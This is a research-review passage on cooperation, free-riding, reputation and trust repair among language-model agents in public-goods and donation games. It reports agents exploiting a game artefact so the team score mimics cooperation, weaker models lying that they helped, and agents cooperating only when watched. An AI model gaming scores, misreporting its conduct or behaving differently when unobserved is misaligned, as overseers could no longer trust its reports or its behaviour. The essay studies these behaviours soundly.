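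Repeating a public-goods game encourages cooperation less than repeating a two-player game does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return. But a group member who stops contributing in response to one free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute, and they may then stop too.

### Restraint in a shared resource

Some shared goods need restraint instead of contributions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the public-goods game, where the incentives are the same every round, from a common-pool resource, where what players take now changes how much is left later. A group can therefore start afresh after a round in which it fails to contribute, but it may have no fish left for another round if it overfishes a lake.

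*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test of restraint. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. Two other scenarios use the same mathematics for grazing sheep and polluting a river.

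When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If all five each take 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons and then 40, which is too little for a third catch of that size.

Even so, overfishing can benefit a selfish agent. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each. The stock recovers only to 80 tons, so the group has to cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to refill the lake. If the agents share that cut equally, the greedy one still ends up 6 tons ahead, while each of the others loses 4.

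Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent. Most models never did so, and many of the smaller ones exhausted the resource in the first month. Adding one newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3 per cent.

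Much of this failure came from a lack of ability. When the models chose a harvest on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the shared resource alive for longer. Without conversation, the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more.

The researchers also tried reminding the models what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, and groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning called universalization, in which a person asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the reminder also included the sustainable amount, so some of the gain may have come from giving the models a number they had failed to calculate.

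*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified version of the fishing game. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive. In the easiest setting, the five agents together needed 35 tons and the lake could supply 50, yet only 52.5 per cent of groups finished all 12 rounds without an agent starving. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 scores, but newer models don't always restrain themselves even when there is enough for everyone.

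When the agents could write laws as computer code and vote on them, the figure rose to 75 per cent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Laws made little difference when the lake could not feed everyone. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups did best when they elected leaders.

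### Why do some reasoning models free-ride?

Experiments with contributions have often found that better reasoning makes agents less cooperative, although GovSim suggests it should help. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single public-goods game with four players. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four, so a player who gave 100 points got 50 of them back. The table shows how many times in 100 trials ordinary models contributed, compared with their reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem at length before answering.

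| Models | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on, so a few free-riders could lead everyone else to contribute less.

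*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a way to deal with free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away from another member.

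Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in a similar experiment. The other three ordinary models averaged about 14 or 15. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged only 5.4, and 69 per cent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. It also usually avoided the group with punishments.

It isn't clear that reasoning itself caused the difference. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort result comes from a single run.

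One possible explanation for the free-riding is that models train on mathematics and code, which they do alone. Li and Shirado similarly suggest that reasoning methods may carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker. But GPT-4o also became less cooperative with no new training. When the researchers had it write out 15 steps of reasoning, its contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent. In one trial, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the way it broke down the problem may have pushed it towards the selfish answer.

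Alternatively, the reasoning models may have understood the game correctly. In a single game with strangers, keeping the 100 points is the best choice for a player who cares only about points, and Li and Shirado told the models that any future interaction was uncertain. This explains the one-shot results well but is less convincing for the 15-round games. There, o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, about what each player would have earned if no one had contributed, while GPT-4o averaged 48.1. A good reasoner should have been able to look for a way to earn more.

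The wording of the instructions also affects how much agents contribute. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), contributions in a repeated three-player game declined faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so a correct reading of the incentives cannot explain the difference.

The best evidence on current models is Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026). The title refers to a problem the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. A team member's effort may be worth more to the team than it costs, but the member bears the whole cost and receives only a share of the benefit. If nobody can observe the effort, the team cannot pay for it directly. The public-goods game has the same incentives, since each of the *N* players receives 1/*N* of the benefit from any contribution.

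In Malenfant's game, two agents each choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one. An agent can answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or give up those points and lose another 0.10 to check its partner's options and post a warning. In one version, a scripted partner always did its part, so a check guaranteed success and added 1 point to the team's total. Checking lowered the checker's score by 0.45 points altogether, so it was always good for the team but benefited the checker only if its share of the added point was above 0.45.

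GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive almost exactly. Across a range of checking costs, it never checked when its share was slightly too small to make checking worthwhile and always checked when its share was slightly larger than necessary. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of the cases where it would lose by doing so, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. Some of its explanations mentioned the loss and put protecting the partner first. But in the full game, where the partner might not do its part, it checked only 26.7 per cent of the time.

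Both models could calculate the selfish choice, but only one consistently made it, so the rest of a model's training probably matters more here than its reasoning ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly found, in a wider comparison, that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time.

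### What happens when agents train

All these experiments tested models that had already been trained. There is much less evidence about training, and none of the studies here trained a language model's weights on the payoffs of an ordinary public-goods game to see whether it would keep contributing.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, came closest with a method called MAC-SPGG. Three small models answer a question in turn, and each sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones. The last answer counts as the team's. The training uses PPO, but it updates a separate controller that chooses settings for each model's output, not the model's own weights. Each agent's reward is

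−cost + (*ρ* / *n*)*C* − *P* (only if *C* < *B*) + *γ*(*c* / *B*)*C*

*C* is the score of the final answer, *n* is the number of agents, and *ρ* / *n* is each agent's share of the benefit. *P* is a penalty that applies if the score falls below a threshold *B*. The last term is a bonus that depends on the quality *c* of the agent's own answer, and *γ* sets the size of the bonus.

Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, every agent contributes in the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. One condition is that *ρ* / *n* exceeds every agent's cost of improving an answer by one point. In the three-player example, this would require a return of more than one token for each token contributed, but the actual return is half a token. The method therefore makes contributing benefit the contributor, so agents don't have to learn to contribute at a loss to themselves. Liang and colleagues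 acknowledge that they aren't trying to solve the classical public-goods problem.

The method had some success in improving teamwork. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same three models scored 93 per cent with the method and 79 per cent without it when each saw only the previous answer. But the strongest of the three, Qwen3-8B, scored 92 per cent on its own after seeing a few worked examples. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much each agent contributed, so one may have done most of the work.

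Malenfant did train language models' weights, though not on the game's payoff. One method had the models imitate scripted examples of checking, warning and choosing, and another rewarded them for matching the correct actions in a valid format. Imitation raised the team success of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent, while the reward alone had little effect. Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller still, learned to contribute by checking its partner's options but rarely passed on what it found, so its teams still almost always failed.

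Malenfant did optimise for the game's score, but by changing the models' instructions rather than their weights. An automated method rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 until its team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The option with the highest visible value had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions told the agents to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original instructions, the model had succeeded in 89.1 per cent of the first set of tests and 100 per cent of the second.

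The agents stopped making the contribution the game was meant to teach, because they had found a way to succeed without it. The team score alone would not have shown this, because it looked like the result of perfect cooperation. Skipping the contribution would be sensible if the pattern they exploited were reliable, but it was an accident of how the game generated its cases.

Researchers have trained small networks more directly, mainly in grid-world games. Clean Up tests whether agents will contribute by cleaning the river, and Harvest tests whether they will leave enough apples for more to grow back. In the experiments described earlier, contracts improved results in Clean Up and Advantage Alignment improved them in a version of Harvest, so cooperation depended on changing the rewards or the learning rule.

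*SocialJax* (2025) provides nine social-dilemma environments that run on graphics processors, which makes them faster than older versions that ran on ordinary processors. Speed matters because agents often need an enormous number of steps to learn these games. Training language models this way would take much longer, since they must generate text for every move. GovSim already gives each agent a reward equal to its catch, so it could become a training environment with little change to the rules. But an agent trained on that reward alone could learn to overfish, for the reason given above.

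### Credit in large groups

A designer who makes the group larger has to decide whether to raise the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, an agent gets back 0.5 of each token it contributes in a group of three, but only 0.15 in a group of ten. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a multiplier of 5 with ten agents, so each agent still gets back half of what it contributes. It loses as much per token as in the three-player game, but each token produces 5 for the group instead of 1.5. Two experiments with the same number of agents can therefore create very different incentives to free-ride.

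Rewarding every agent with the group's total removes the temptation but makes learning harder. With a multiplier of 1.5, one player's token raises the total by 0.5 whatever the group's size. If each of the others contributes half the time at random, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(*N* − 1) / 2

The random variation is about 0.35 tokens with three players and 2.5 with 101. With 101 players, it is five times the effect the agent has to detect. The number of games the agent needs to detect that effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of other players.

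A simulated environment can solve this problem by replaying a game with only one agent's action changed. In the example, the total would differ by exactly 0.5, with no noise from the other players. Malenfant's CREDIT method uses this idea. It creates several versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, then compares the results when an agent checks and when it doesn't. The agent gets credit only if checking improves the result in every version, so a rule based on visible values cannot earn it. Models optimised this way continued to check after the pattern changed, although some of the smaller ones still made poor use of the warnings. So far, CREDIT has been used to improve instructions, and each comparison requires extra runs of the game.

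### Agents that leave the work to others

Team rewards can also let some agents idle. In the basic game every contribution raises the total, but many real goods need only a certain number of contributors. If two agents can keep a river clean, a third has nothing to gain by helping, even when all three share the same reward. The third agent may be right to do something else, but it may then never learn to clean. If its usual partners are replaced by others who also never learned, the river stays dirty.

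MAC-SPGG's bonus discourages idling by scoring each agent's own answer. But an agent that answers correctly gets the bonus even if the next agent would have found the answer without its help. A better measure of an agent's contribution would be how much worse the final answer gets without that agent's work. Designers can also reassign roles between games and sometimes remove the agent that usually does the work, so that every agent practices noticing when its help is needed.

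### Who pays for punishment

Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable, but the punishers have to spend their own tokens. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, suppose all seven agents are in one group and one keeps its 20 tokens. Contributing them would return 20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6 tokens, to that agent, so it gains about 15.4 by free-riding. Each token spent on punishment removes three from the free-rider, so the others need to spend six to cancel the gain.

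If the free-rider then contributes in later rounds, every other member gains 4.6 tokens a round. An agent that paid for the whole punishment would recover its six tokens in two rounds, but the other five would get the same benefit without paying. Each agent would therefore prefer someone else to punish, which creates a second free-rider problem. The researchers also changed the agents' displayed identities every round, so a punisher couldn't easily check whether its target had improved.

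Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward token only moves from one agent to another. In its single run, o3-mini at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens a round but earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed the least of the four ordinary models but almost never punished, and it earned the most. A training environment that measured only contributions would have ranked GPT-4o below Llama and missed how much punishment reduced some groups' earnings.

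People in the earlier human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every language model did the reverse. Rewarding avoids waste, but the rewards have to continue for as long as members contribute. Once everyone contributes, nobody has to spend points on punishment, provided that potential free-riders still expect to be punished. Reasoning may weaken that expectation. In a separate game, Li and Shirado let models give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had harmed someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 per cent of trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59 per cent, though the other model families showed no consistent pattern.

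Agents that lose reward each time they punish a free-rider will tend to learn during training to stop punishing, and free-riding can then return. The designer can prevent this by giving each agent points that it can use only for punishment, or by deducting the same amount from every group member's reward whenever someone punishes. Both rules make it easier to enforce contributions, but an agent trained only under them gets no practice at punishing when it alone loses reward for doing so.

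## How can reputation be built into a training environment?

An agent can punish a free-rider by refusing to help it. This saves the resources that helping would use, whereas imposing a fine uses up some of the punisher's own. Reputation lets agents punish strangers this way, because they can see how a new partner has treated others. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, as distinct from direct reciprocity, in which an agent responds only to how its partner has treated it.

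### The donation game

In the donation game, agents meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself, or do nothing. Both then move on to new partners, so the recipient can't return the favour.

Suppose donors help everyone except recipients they know to have refused somebody last time, and the chance that a donor knows a recipient's record is *q*. An agent that refuses to help saves *c* now. The next time it is a recipient, it loses *b* with probability *q*. Helping therefore pays if

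*qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *b*

If a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 3, a selfish agent will donate only if the chance that a later donor knows its record is above 1/3. If half of all donors know the record, refusing saves the agent 1 point but loses it 1.5 on average. If only a quarter know it, the average loss is 0.75, so the agent refuses. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, trace this condition to 1998 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

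Cooperation unravels if selfish agents know which round is the last, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that public records do not prevent this. If the game has no last round and all records are public, helping can be an equilibrium as long as a point in the next round is worth at least *c* / *b* points now. But refusing everyone is also an equilibrium, because a good record has no value when nobody acts on it.

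### Why counting good deeds fails

The simplest record is an image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. A donor that refuses to help a known defector therefore lowers its own score, and the next donor may refuse to help it. With the numbers above and half of donors informed, the donor saves 1 point by refusing but loses 1.5, so a selfish donor would rather help the defector. Once enough agents help everyone, defectors lose nothing by defecting, and they can spread.

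The remedy is to judge a refusal by the recipient's reputation. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under image scoring and under two rules that consider the recipient's reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
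| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging are two of the "leading eight", the rules that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s as able to keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient.

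These rules need more information than image scoring does. To judge whether A was right to refuse B, an observer must know B's reputation at the time, which depends on how B treated C, and so on. Either someone must update a label for every agent after each meeting, or agents must read a chain of past encounters. If observers disagree about B, some of them will also mistake A's justified refusal for a selfish one.

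### Agents that learn from scratch

A good rule for assigning reputations is not enough to make learning agents cooperate. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten simple agents in a two-way version of the game, where both players decide at once whether to help. Each agent learned a table of values for helping or refusing partners with each label, and a central observer assigned the labels by stern judging. When the benefit was five times the cost, the agents cooperated hardly more than under a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful peers, had predicted as much as 75 per cent cooperation at that ratio. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learning agents reached only about 40 per cent.

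A label helps only if other agents respond to it. Untrained agents don't, just as untrained partners in a repeated game don't reciprocate, so the agents learned to defect and ignore the labels.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two additions, both at the lower ratio. The first was a group of fixed agents that helped only partners with a good label. When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the learners reliably came to cooperate, because a good label was worth having from the start. The second was an extra reward based on what an agent's policy would earn against a copy of itself. This alone raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent, partly because some agents learned to help partners labelled good and others learned to help partners labelled bad. With both additions, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent even when fixed agents made up only 5 per cent of the population.

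The task became much harder when the agents also had to assign the labels. They earned nothing for judging well, and with no changes to the setup they all learned to defect. Reaching 80 per cent cooperation required both the extra reward and a population in which half the agents were fixed. The learners usually settled on image scoring, the rule that is unstable in theory. The many fixed agents may have sustained it by continuing to punish defectors.

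*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with reputation. The reward for a kind act reaches the agent only after somebody has judged the act, others have heard the judgement, and one of them has met the agent and decided to help. Most of what happens in the meantime is unrelated to the act. The paper's learner uses only public observations to model how other agents judge and respond, then uses that model to calculate how changing its own behaviour would affect its later rewards. In a population that already followed one of the established rules, it earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, while four standard methods ended up acting the same way whatever the partner's reputation. This is good evidence that a learner can join a society with working norms, but not that learners can develop those norms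 themselves.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained ten small networks to create their own norms. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before acting, it combines its scores with those of its neighbours. After acting, it revises its score for the partner using their last two encounters. The agents learned to cooperate from the game's rewards, while agents trained with ordinary PPO ended up defecting. Training also used a term, separate from these rewards, that pulled each agent's scores towards its neighbours' average, which helped the group agree.

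Removing gossip reduced cooperation considerably, and removing direct experience prevented it altogether. The second result suggests that cooperation depended partly on direct reciprocity, since the same agents could meet again. Agents also followed strange norms when every agent could hear from every other. They tended to refuse partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had recently refused. A developer would find it hard to tell from such scores which agents to trust.

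### Language models with records and gossip

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test with language models. Twelve copies of a model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. For every unit a donor gave away, the recipient got two. A donor saw what its recipient had last given, what that recipient's earlier partner had given, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents met twice. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

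On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little and GPT-4o became less generous. But Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, Claude improved less and Gemini's small gains disappeared. More history might not have helped, since Vallinder and Hughes found informally that the models they tried could not use the full record.

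These models are now old, and the experiment could not fully separate selection from drift. Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, regardless of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in its own experiment by adding a condition without selection.

Later systems let agents talk about one another. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet and tested it with 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some instructed to be prosocial and others to be selfish. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner with a score, and decides whether to gossip and whether to stay connected to that partner. The table shows the share of cooperative choices at the end of three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an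 investment game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little here, probably because the agents could learn enough from their own encounters. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing partners, because Ren and colleagues didn't test removing only that ability.

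Zhu and colleagues tested gossip in a donation game where agents never met the same partner twice, so they needed gossip to learn how a partner had behaved. In their ALIGN system, each recipient publicly comments on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, five models helped at least 94 per cent of the time, and the other three averaged between 60 and 73 per cent, with large differences between runs.

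ALIGN's results also complicate the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode never helped without gossip and always helped with it. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some ordinary models kept helping. The reasoning models seem to have followed the incentives, which favoured cooperation only when a good reputation would bring benefits later.

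None of these language-model experiments updated the models' weights. Vallinder and Hughes passed on written strategies, while RepuNet and ALIGN changed the agents' prompts and memory. Only the small learners described earlier were trained, so the work covered here has not yet shown that practice with reputation makes a language model better at earning a reputation or judging those of others.

### Writing the record

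The game's software can write an accurate record because it processes every move. This works well early in training, when agents still have to learn that records matter. But agents that always receive correct labels get no practice at judging conduct, and few real markets have an observer who sees everything.

Using a language model as the judge brings in that model's own norms. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge examples of people helping or refusing to help. The models disagreed, and their differences greatly affected cooperation in a mathematical model of a population that adopted their judgements. Prompts could change the judgements. A designer should therefore state when refusing to help is justified and test the judge on that rule. Otherwise, the choice of judge may determine whether agents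 learn to punish defectors or never to refuse anybody.

If agents write the record themselves, they need to agree on what its entries mean. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agents' written comments with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full comments. In a comment, an agent can explain that a donor refused because the recipient was a defector, a reason that image scoring leaves out.

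Comments can also be false or one-sided. About 90 per cent of the gossip in RepuNet's energy-saving game was positive, so agents heard more about whom to trust than whom to avoid. Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. In another test, donors could describe their own conduct. Strong reasoning models were mostly honest, but some weaker ones defected and claimed to have helped.

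Training could make lying more common. Lin and colleagues' learner chooses its gossip to increase its own future reward, and that reward doesn't favour the truth. Designers could give reporters a reputation too and check some of their claims. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) shows how a reporter can get around a simple version of this system by mixing true and false reports. If true and false reports count equally, even a reporter that files two false reports for every true one can keep a positive score indefinitely.

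Making a false report count three times as much helps, but a reporter that lies half the time still levels off at 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The paper's remedy is to make each successive false report cost more than the one before. Ignoring the starting values, a reporter with *v* true reports and *f* false ones then scores

*v* / (*v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

After ten true and ten false reports, the score is 10 / (10 + 165), or about 0.06. But the same formula eventually gives low scores to honest reporters that make occasional mistakes, so old errors have to expire. A reporter that is wrong 1 per cent of the time scores 0.86 after 1,000 reports and only 0.06 after 100,000.

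Records of conduct need a time limit, or one mistake can exclude an agent for good. If the limit is too short, an agent can take what it wants and wait for the record to clear. Suppose agents alternate between giving and receiving, and each gift takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver. A cooperator then earns 2 points per pair of turns, which an excluded agent misses. To deter an agent from stealing 20 points, the record must last for more than ten pairs of turns. Trust repair concerns how an agent might shorten its exclusion by making amends.

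Building reputation directly into the reward can increase losses for agents with good reputations. Song and colleagues point out this flaw in LR2, an earlier method that multiplies an agent's game reward by a factor that rises with its reputation. An agent with a neutral reputation gets half of each gain or loss, and one with a perfect reputation gets all of it. An agent that helps and gets nothing back therefore loses twice as much with a perfect reputation as with a neutral one. Leaving the game's rewards alone and letting other agents respond to the record avoids this problem.

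### New names and chosen partners

An agent can also escape its record by changing its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that builds a good reputation, uses it to take a large payoff and then returns under a new identity. If new identities are easy enough to get, the threat of a bad reputation may no longer deter the agent.

In the same alternating game, donors might help newcomers by default. An agent that always helps gives up 1 point and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. A second agent refuses to help, changes its name before its turn to receive, and gets the full 3. If new names are free, it gains 1 point more than the first agent each time. Charging more than 1 point per name would make this unprofitable. But if somebody entrusts the agent with 20 points that it can keep, the charge would have to exceed 20.

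Donors could instead refuse to help newcomers until those newcomers have helped somebody. The agent that changed its name would then receive nothing on its next turn, so it would no longer gain by refusing to help. This rule also hurts honest newcomers, who get nothing if their first turn is to receive. A deposit that agents get back after a period of good conduct would be fairer if newcomers can afford it.

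Each agent could keep one name throughout a game and get a new one in the next. Partners would then have to judge it by its record instead of memorising which names belong to cooperators. Some games should let agents pay to change their names, so that agents learn how much to trust a newcomer. When names are cheap, one owner can also create several agents that praise each other, which is a harder test than the two liars in ALIGN.

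Reputation has more effect when agents can choose their partners. In RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones, which protected the clusters from exploitation. In training, though, cooperators may soon meet only other cooperators and get no practice with defectors, and isolated agents have few chances to show that they have changed. Assigning some partners at random would keep encounters with both defectors and reformed agents in the training data.

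### Conduct in unrecorded rounds

The condition *qb* > *c* also implies that a selfish agent will stop helping when nobody can learn what it did, because *q* is then zero and refusing always earns more. Training with reputation may therefore teach an agent to help only when others are watching.

Some evidence supports this objection. When Song and colleagues placed one of their trained agents among partners with different strategies, it helped unconditional cooperators slightly less often than it helped partners who responded to its reputation. It didn't fully exploit the cooperators, because news of its refusals would have reached the other partners. The models in ALIGN that helped only when there was gossip fit the same pattern, although their prompts told them to pursue their own interests.

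An agent that is unsure whether it is being watched may behave well for a while. If it loses 1 point by helping and gains 3 when the help is recorded, even a selfish agent will help as long as it thinks the chance of being recorded is above one in three. This stops working once the agent can reliably tell which situations are recorded.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide the basis for a test in *SODE*, where they have a language model play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma under two conditions. They tell the model either that future partners will see its choice or that its choice is anonymous and will leave no record. The measure is the cooperation rate in public minus the rate in private.

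To test the effect of training, a developer could run the public and private conditions on a model before and after it trains with reputation, and on a copy that trained in the same game without any records. Both cooperation rates matter, because the gap between them is zero for an agent that never cooperates as well as for one that always does. If cooperation rose from 40 to 95 per cent in public but fell from 40 to 10 per cent in private, the training would have taught the model to manage its reputation and made it less inclined to help when unobserved. Varying how much payoff the agent loses by helping would show how much it is willing to give up when it expects nothing in return.

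The test should also include rounds where the agent has to work out whether anyone is watching, because it will rarely be told this in real situations. The developer must keep the unrecorded rounds out of the weight updates. If the agent trains on the ordinary game rewards from those rounds, each refusal earns it an extra point, and it learns to defect whenever it sees that nobody is keeping a record. The developer could penalise those refusals, since the software can still detect them, but the agent might then learn only that rounds described as unrecorded still affect its score. A fair test after such training would need situations that look different from all the unrecorded rounds the agent has seen.

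## Can agents learn to repair trust after a breach?

Partners that exclude an agent with a bad record give up whatever they could have gained by working with it again. If the breach was an accident or the agent has since changed, the exclusion hurts both sides, and repairing trust could end the exclusion before the record expires.

An agent trusts another when it accepts a risk that depends on what the other does, for example by acting on the other's answer without checking it. Trust in this sense can be observed in behaviour, so researchers don't have to decide what a language model believes or feels. After a breach, the offender can repair trust by admitting what it did, compensating the victim and behaving better. The victim can forgive by taking the risk again. An agent may be good at repairing trust and bad at forgiving, or the reverse, and training could teach either skill alone.

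### How much should a victim forgive?

A single mistaken defection can set two tit-for-tat players punishing each other in turn. Another mistake may end the feud, but it is just as likely to turn it into mutual defection. Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, a quarter both defecting, and half with one defecting against the other. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each averages

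¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.5

instead of the 2 points they would get without mistakes. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average. It only makes each phase last longer, whether good or bad.

Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made well known in 1992, ends these feuds by sometimes forgiving a defection. It cooperates after cooperation and, with probability *g*, after a defection. If *g* is too high, other players can exploit it. A player who defects once gains 1 point, then loses 2 points in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. Defecting once therefore lowers the player's expected score if 2(1 − *g*) > 1, or *g* < 1/2. A player who always defects gets 3 points when the partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 2*g*. This also exceeds the 2 points from mutual cooperation only when *g* is above 1/2.

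For other payoffs, let *T* be the reward for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The most a patient player can safely forgive is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)

Both equal 1/2 here. The limit is lower if the game may end soon, because retaliation may never happen. If the chance of another round is *δ*, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*δ), or 37.5 per cent when *δ* is 0.8.

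The table shows average points per round for two generous players who each err in 1 per cent of their moves, and for a player who always defects against one of them.

| Defections forgiven | Two generous players | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 2.60 |

Most of the benefit comes from forgiving one defection in ten, so a designer has little reason to train agents to forgive at a rate close to the limit.

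Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, which gives the offender no reason to make amends. In contrite tit-for-tat, the offender ends the feud by cooperating while its partner retaliates, then continuing to cooperate because it accepts that the retaliation was fair. Over the three rounds, the offender scores 3, 0 and 2 points, and the victim scores 0, 3 and 2. Compared with mutual cooperation, the offender gains 1 point from its mistake and loses 2 by accepting the punishment, and the victim never has to take an extra risk. This works only if the offender knows that it made a mistake. If the victim misreads a cooperative move as a defection, neither side knows that anyone should make amends.

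### Measuring trust by what agents check

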